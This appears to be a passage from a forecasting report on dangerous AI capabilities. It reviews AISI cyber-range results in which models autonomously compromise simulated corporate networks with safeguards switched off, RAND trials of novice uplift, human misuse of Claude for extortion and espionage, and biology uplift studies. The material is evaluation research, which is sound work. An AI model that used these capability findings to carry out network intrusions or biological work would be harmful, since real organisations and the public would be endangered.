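The token limit keeps AISI's results comparable over time, but it hides much of what the newest models can do. AISI and the security company Irregular raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and that models solved around 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Older models gained less from the higher limit. A run under the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so cost is not much of an obstacle for a criminal.

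Token budget has a large effect on measured time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the frontier 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress, so a tester's choice of budget can shift the date of H by a year.

The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one.

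A fixed token limit affects long tasks most, because tasks that take people longer also require more tokens. An agent (a model that works through a task on its own using software tools) needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A model may therefore fail a long task only because it ran out of tokens. Both longer attempts and more attempts help, and Irregular suggests judging the economics by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50.

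More computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual budget. A model that guesses what somebody wants usually can't check the guess until the person reacts, so bigger budgets may bring H forward but do little for P.

### Attacks on whole simulated networks

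Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, while a cyber range tests whether a model can combine skills, keep track of what it has learned, and recover when something fails. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Before April 2026, the best model completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. AISI reported at the time that Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, which illustrates how a developer can improve on the best result without announcing a new model. However, ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%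 for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the improvement between versions could partly be luck.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

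Both ranges are easier than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, AISI has built in a route for it to find, nobody is defending the system, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access.

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and contains no planted attack route. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every run they completed.

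In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

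Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply an underlying success rate above roughly 74%, again at 95% confidence, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. How the models succeeded may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the test:

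- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do. For dating H this is the right setting.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The runs don't show whether a model could avoid detection, hold on to its access or do real damage.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but in effect they began as an intruder who already has a foothold.
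- The network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users. That gave the models fewer ways in and also less to find their way around.

The foothold is the most awkward of these, because Zero Energy has no planted route and so was supposed to test whether models could find a way in. So far, the results show that the models can take over a well-built network from a starting point inside it. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starting points separately.

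Models are further from the top score on Irregular's tests, which use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard challenges from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for AI.

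### People with chatbots, and agents working alone

Cyber ranges measure what a model can do by itself. A harm threshold for a novice also depends on whether a person can get the model to do it, which a trial with human participants can test directly. AISI commissioned such a trial from the research organization RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave cybersecurity challenges to 157 people of differing skill between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had access to AI chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

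AI generally did not make participants significantly more likely, in the statistical sense, to complete a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference was also not statistically significant.

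A result like that is weak evidence of no effect. With about 78 people in each group and around half of each group succeeding, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points, and a larger one once researchers split the groups by skill, so the trial could have missed a useful amount of help for novices. Half of the participants with AI also had a model refuse to answer at least once. The trial therefore measured uplift with safeguards on, which understates the uplift that matters for a threshold defined with safeguards off.

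RAND then retested the same challenges with models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The researchers used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own programs, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung. Technically skilled people had failed some of the same challenges with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025.

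The two studies measure different things. No novices took part in the retest, so the claim that novices can now do this is inferred from the simplicity of the instructions. This inference seems fair for anyone able to install the software. The retest also used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, and its results don't separate the effects of these two changes. One agent saved time and money by building on what a different model had left behind on the target, so its figures are lower than they would have been from a fresh start.

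Even so, the change is too large for these reservations to explain. Within a few months, results on the harder attacks went from almost nobody succeeding to every challenge being solved. Human trials also take long enough that their results can be out of date when published. When RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026, customers could already buy access to models that solved its challenges unaided. For H, a null result from a human trial therefore applies only to the models tested, not to those on sale when the report comes out.

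### How far open-weight models trail

A criminal who can't get past a company's safeguards has to wait for an open-weight model to match the company's model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. It matched the four-month-older Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, on the ranges. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has only a few ranges. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is within AISI's 4–7 month range.

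Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. A range run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than GLM-5.2, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Claude.

Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and later published its weights, as TechInformed confirmed. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

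The size of the lag now depends on the measure. Kimi K3's first success came a little over three months after Mythos Preview's. But it averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6 in February, which makes the lag five months. Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models of the summer, which averaged 28.5 steps. On a test of developing attacks on recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser, those models reached the most severe outcome in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 reached it in none.

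AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 has only partly matched that jump. The Zero Energy results cover three OpenAI models and no open-weight ones, so the current gap between open-weight models and the frontier is uncertain.

### Tests without defenders

The main objections to all these tests are that real networks have people defending them and that the defenders also have AI. Sperisen and colleagues raise both objections to their own results, and each needs a different answer.

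The absence of live defenders makes the tests easier. Models that never have to hide may be clumsy at it, and a security team that spots them in the first hour could stop an attack that needs 15 hours. How much this matters depends on the harm threshold. Many organizations have weak defenses and nobody watching at night. The Mythos Preview results are good evidence that AI crossed the threshold for attacks on small networks of that kind, starting from a foothold, in April 2026. For well-built networks without a live security team, Zero Energy suggests September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, with the caveat that the attack again starts from a foothold. These tests don't provide a date for networks with an active security team.

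Real incidents fill some of the gap. Peters cites two that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, when models were much weaker. In one, a low-skilled criminal used Claude to break into at least 17 organizations and extort them. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. People directed both campaigns, so neither shows what AI can do alone against defenders, but the targets were real organizations rather than simulated ones. The tests also leave out things that would help an attacker, such as human guidance at a difficult moment or a budget larger than the tester allows.

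AI's help to defenders matters more for estimating harm than for measuring what a model can do. AISI, for example, used frontier models to find configuration errors in its own cloud systems and fixed them. But someone has to run the search and make the repairs, which is easier for a research institute with many security specialists than for a small hospital. Defenders with early access to the best closed models get a head start about as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models, which shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

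Testing against active defenders would reveal more about cyberattack capability than more tests on undefended ranges. AISI is adding active defenses to its ranges. Such tests cost more to build, and their results will depend on how good the defenders are, so evaluators will have to specify the defenders as carefully as the attacker.

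## Measuring how much AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Testers can have an AI agent carry out a simulated cyberattack from start to finish, repeat the test many times, and count the successes. They can't test biological weapons this way, because making one takes physical work with living material and it would be unethical to ask volunteers to attempt it. Researchers instead measure parts of the problem in three ways. They grade a model's answers to hard biology questions. They give similar questions to untrained people, some with AI and some without. They also have untrained people do harmless laboratory experiments that require some of the same skills.

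The three methods gave very different results for the AI models of mid-2025. The models outscored most experts on the questions. Novices with AI were more than three times as accurate as novices without it. In the laboratory, however, novices with AI completed the main task about as often as novices with only the internet. Any judgment of how close those models came to a biological harm threshold depends largely on how one explains the laboratory result.

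### What biology benchmarks test

The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology lab work. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. With five statements, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Expert virologists average about 22%.

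OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of those experts on questions in their own specialties in early 2025, according to a METR post (2026) by a co-author of the later laboratory trial. Scores have risen since. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests models for developers, gives GPT-6.2 Astra about 61% on the VCT, about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model improved on one of SecureBio's other knowledge tests but did worse on two, so SecureBio saw no step change. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, which suits a harm threshold defined with safeguards off.

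When models scored below experts, companies could use such tests to argue that a model added little risk. That argument no longer works, but a high score doesn't show that a model adds a lot of risk, because benchmarks don't test whether the person using it can ask the right questions, recognize bad answers and do the work.

Some newer benchmarks come closer to everyday laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative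 could lose marks. Still, knowing the relevant biology and noticing when it matters seem to be separate abilities, and a novice depends on the AI for both.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 routine tasks with a similar purpose. It uses raw experimental data because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results, which a novice working alone would face most days.

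### Novices working at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether people can turn a model's knowledge into better answers of their own. The researchers, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, used eight sets of biology tasks and two groups of novices:

- Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it.
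- Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer tasks involving code. Each typically did one task, either with AI or without.

Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The others had ordinary internet search. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

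AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. According to the study's summary, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of about 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. The effect is still large, and the interval is far from 1, the value that would mean no effect.

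Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the VCT they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

The models usually scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found some of those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early, so this result may be unreliable.

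AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers gave everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, which probably left AI with much less to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Refusals mattered little elsewhere, as about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

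Only ten people answered the written questions, so their particular habits could have affected the size of the gain. But the gain appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks, so it is hard to dismiss. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely sure, those with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and those without averaged about 35%. Wrong answers matter more in a laboratory than on a test because they can waste several days of work.

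### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI help in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers, most of whom work at Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were not new to science.

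The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to work out how to complete five tasks without written procedures or technical help from staff. Three of the tasks formed the core workflow: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

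Several features make the comparison fair. All participants took the same four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

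| Outcome | AI plus internet | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but chance easily explains the difference. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The cell-culture result came closest to significance, and it was significant among those who attended regularly. AI users also completed the cell-culture task about six days sooner.

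Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube, which was part of the baseline, as their most useful resource.

### Why nine completions leave so much open

The trial was large enough to detect the difference the researchers expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core workflow. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. But only nine people completed it, four in one group and five in the other, which is too few to distinguish between very different effects of AI.

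If AI doubled a novice's chance of completing the workflow from 5% to 10%, the AI group would still do no better than the internet group in about one in seven trials of this size. Three more completions in the AI group would have raised its rate to 9.1%, more than a third higher than the internet group's 6.6%.

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24, which would mean AI cut the chance of success by about three quarters, to 2.62, which would mean AI raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

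The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than an outcome registered in advance, but it includes the tasks on which many people succeeded.

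They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and AI users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 21 comparisons are far from independent: anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The result fits best with AI helping people get started and get further without much increasing the number who finish.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right if "large" means a tripling. But the forecasters expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, which lies inside both intervals. Their clearest mistake was to overestimate how many novices would finish at all.

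The results don't translate directly into a chance of making a weapon. The work was easier than it would be for someone starting alone, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks or get more practice with AI, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

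### When the AI's advice was wrong

The trial's main result could mean that novices had good instructions but lacked the manual skill to carry them out, or that the instructions were bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on an attempt by SecureBio and RAND to distinguish between these explanations using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI.

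They looked closely at DNA assembly, the one task that AI users completed less often than internet users. Participants first decide which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them, which they can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that manual work was the main obstacle.

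The notebooks changed the count because they showed that many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 AI users who requested anything, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did.

If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Manual work also remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of those 29 still failed. But poor advice explains a good part of the failure, at a step where AI should have been most useful. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that AI users requested materials sooner than internet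 users but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but novices would still have to understand it, trust it and act on it. Participants in the computer-based study often got less out of the models than the models could produce alone.

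### How long does hands-on skill take to learn?

People who doubt that AI adds much biological danger often point to tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and comes mainly from practice. They argue that even much better instructions from a chatbot wouldn't give a novice the manual skill or judgment of an experienced scientist. If so, models could answer every question on the VCT correctly long before they reached the harm threshold for novices.

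Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

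They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year as evidence that basic skills are common. Most of those people had teachers and working laboratories, so the numbers are better evidence of how many people have the skills than of how quickly a person could learn them alone.

The Active Site trial is better evidence on learning without a mentor, and it partly supports SecureBio. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult for beginners because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it within eight weeks. The trial also partly supports the doubters, because about 94% of all participants did not complete the full workflow. However, the reanalysis shows that some of those failures had little to do with manual skill.

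The disagreement is largely about what a given harm requires. A known agent with a forgiving procedure might need only skills that take weeks to learn, while working with a new one would probably involve failures that nobody has documented. SecureBio's argument depends mostly on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills, which is difficult to check in public because detailed evidence for it would itself be dangerous. SecureBio staff also contributed to the computer-based study and the reanalysis, so these sources are less independent than they may seem. The evidence supports treating the need for hands-on skill as a delay of uncertain length, so it is a poor reason to assume that H for novices is far away.

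### What tests of 2026 models add

No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models has appeared. Developers have published tests of planning and research, along with their own judgments.

*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people used AI to write plans for virology work. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. None of the plans was complete. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, no plan was judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The planning results suggest progress, but Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, Opus 4.6, so either the trial was noisy or abilities don't improve with every release.

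In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That meets the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the upper threshold because it couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

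The judgment about known weapons and the Active Site estimate can both be true. Multiplying a novice's chance of success by 1.4 may count as meaningful help, but a novice who started at 6.6% would still fail more than nine times in ten. Whether H has passed for novices therefore depends on whether the threshold requires a noticeable improvement or a realistic chance of success. Anthropic's wording is closer to the first, while a definition based on making serious harm feasible requires something closer to the second.

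Results for experts also show both speed and poor judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews each major release, quotes Anthropic's account of a November trial in which teams had 16 hours for a research task. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. The trial had no unaided group for comparison, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the upper threshold but wanted Anthropic to say what score would have crossed it.

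Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work by itself. OpenAI similarly said it had no threshold yet for a worrying result. The test is relevant to the dispute over hands-on skill because a novice would need less of that skill if a model could operate an automated laboratory, though the simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility. Two experts in pandemic science also asked the model open-ended questions to elicit new threat ideas, and found it weak at combining known concepts creatively.

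Reports of real misuse don't settle how much AI helps novices either. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic did not take them as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. It instead drew attention to research efforts associated with hostile states, whose scientists are not novices.

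### Why biology has no doubling time

Cyber testers can run each new model on the same large set of tasks as soon as it comes out. The only large trial of novices in a laboratory used models from one summer, so its results can't show how AI's effect on novices changes as new models come out.

A second trial might not give a useful estimate of the rate of progress either. Suppose researchers repeated the work with newer models and estimated that AI doubled the success rate, with an interval as wide as the first. The two intervals would overlap so much that the data would be consistent with both no progress and very fast progress.

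The ratio is also an awkward measure of a model's ability, because its maximum depends on how hard the task is without AI. In cell culture, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so even a perfect assistant could multiply the success rate by only 1.8. In the core workflow, where 6.6% succeeded, the ratio could reach 15. A trend in the ratio across trials would mean little unless they all used the same tasks and similar participants.

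Benchmarks provide many scores with known dates, but a percentage can't keep doubling. A model that scores 61% on the VCT can't double its score even once, though it may still have much to learn. The Active Site result also shows that benchmark scores are weak evidence of success in the lab.

Laboratory trials are slow for practical reasons as well. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. The METR post proposes running a new trial every six months, with benchmarks in between. At that pace, collecting four data points would take 18 months.

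Most of a trial's cost is fixed, however, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group a model from mid-2025 and another group a current one, then compare the groups' results on the same tasks in the same laboratory. Each group would have to be much larger than 77 people, or the tasks easier, to avoid getting only a handful of completions again.

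## Defining accurate preference modeling as a threshold

The laws and company frameworks described above set levels at which a model becomes dangerous, but none defines when a model predicts people's preferences accurately enough. This is unsurprising, because they exist to tell developers when to take precautions, and few people think better predictions of what a customer wants call for any. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) comes closer, proposing a statistical way to justify replacing human data labelers with AI. This could serve as a threshold for that one use.

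Anyone who wants a date for P therefore has to define the threshold from scratch by deciding what the model should predict, whose answers count as correct, how closely predictions must match them, and how many serious mistakes to allow.

### Five things a model might predict

The table lists five targets, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Target | Example | What accurate prediction would suffice for |
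|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moral and social judgments | Is it acceptable to shout in church? | Screening out actions that almost everyone would reject |
| A typical rater's choice between two answers | Which of these emails is better? | Training a general-purpose assistant, or choosing among drafts |
| A group's spread of opinion | What share of residents would accept higher fares? | Forecasting surveys, and noticing when a question divides people |
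| One person's choices | Would this client take the morning train? | Acting for that person in routine matters that are easy to reverse |
| Considered judgment on contested or new questions | Which of two untried research plans is more promising? | Standing in for people on decisions they haven't yet thought through |

The order of difficulty isn't strict, since a person with fixed habits may be easier to predict than a divided electorate. But success on one target doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, a model can correctly estimate that 60% of residents favor a plan without being able to predict which residents do.

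Models already predict ordinary social judgments very accurately. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested models on 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Americans had rated how appropriate each one was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Three other models beat at least 96% of participants. The comparison favors the models, because the researchers asked them to estimate the average but asked participants for their personal ratings.

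Predicting what a typical rater prefers is different from predicting how opinions vary among raters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled choices can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. This claim seems too strong, since in the usual formula a unanimous choice pushes two scores far apart and an even split leaves them equal. But equal scores could mean either that raters hold strong opposing views or that nobody cares, and those situations call for different decisions.

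The evidence is thinnest for considered judgment on new questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model tested matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. These labels may not reflect considered judgment. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

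### The human ceiling

A model can't score 100% if the people it is predicting contradict one another or themselves. The human ceiling is the best score that their inconsistency allows.

Suppose two raters compare the same pairs of answers. They share one true preference about each pair, but each sometimes picks the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading it. Each rater is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The raters agree when both are right, which has probability p × p, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So

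agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If they agree 65% of the time, then 2p² − 2p + 1 = 0.65, and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.65 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.3) / 2 ≈ 0.77.

The equation's second solution, 0.23, would mean that the raters are usually wrong. A perfect model always picks the answer that both raters truly prefer. It matches one rater's label only when that rater is right, so it scores about 77%.

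The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because two raters both make mistakes, while a perfect model makes none. A model can therefore match people more often than they match each other without having any information they lack. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labeled 168 images, and pairs of them agreed 58% of the time on average. An AI judge matched the majority label 68% of the time. Some of that lead comes from comparing the judge with the majority label, which is wrong less often than one person's label. If each rater is right 77% of the time, a majority of three is right 87% of the time and a majority of five 92%.

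A low ceiling also makes good models look mediocre. With raters like those in the example, a model that is right 90% of the time would match a rater's label 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.23 ≈ 72% of the time. Guessing would match 50% of the time, so 72% is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

The calculation can also overstate the ceiling because it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose raters agree 80% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the rest. Average agreement is still 65%, but the ceiling is 89% on the easier half and 50% on the harder half, or about 69% overall.

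*TripScore* (2025) extends the formula to more than two possible answers and checks it against data. Travel experts chose among three possible answers when comparing trip plans and agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. All three experts agreed on about 59% of the plans, as the formula predicts for that level of accuracy.

That check supports the arithmetic, but not the assumption that the experts shared one true preference. The figures would be the same if nobody made a mistake and an average of 16% of experts per question preferred something else. In that case, a model that knew each expert's tastes could in principle reach 100%.

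### How often raters agree

Agreement depends heavily on what people are judging. In *MKA* (2026), raters checked professional work against factual criteria, such as whether a computed value was correct. In *GDPval* (2025), people compared work from their own occupation and spent over an hour on each comparison. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), raters compared research ideas and could call a tie.

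| What people judged | How often two people agreed |
|---|---|
| Whether work met factual criteria (*MKA*) | 99.8% |
| Trip plans (*TripScore*) | 71.7% |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% |
| Safety research proposals, first impressions (Baig and colleagues) | 53% |
| Safety research proposals, confident judgments after discussion (Baig and colleagues) | 68% |
| Research ideas, ties allowed (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | 44% |

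The raters chose opposite sides only 10% of the time, even though the 44% figure looks worse than guessing between two options. Most of the other mismatches involved a tie. Similarly, in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. The researchers had recruited six annotators but left out the one who agreed least with the rest. This may have been justified, but it makes the remaining five look more consistent than the original six.

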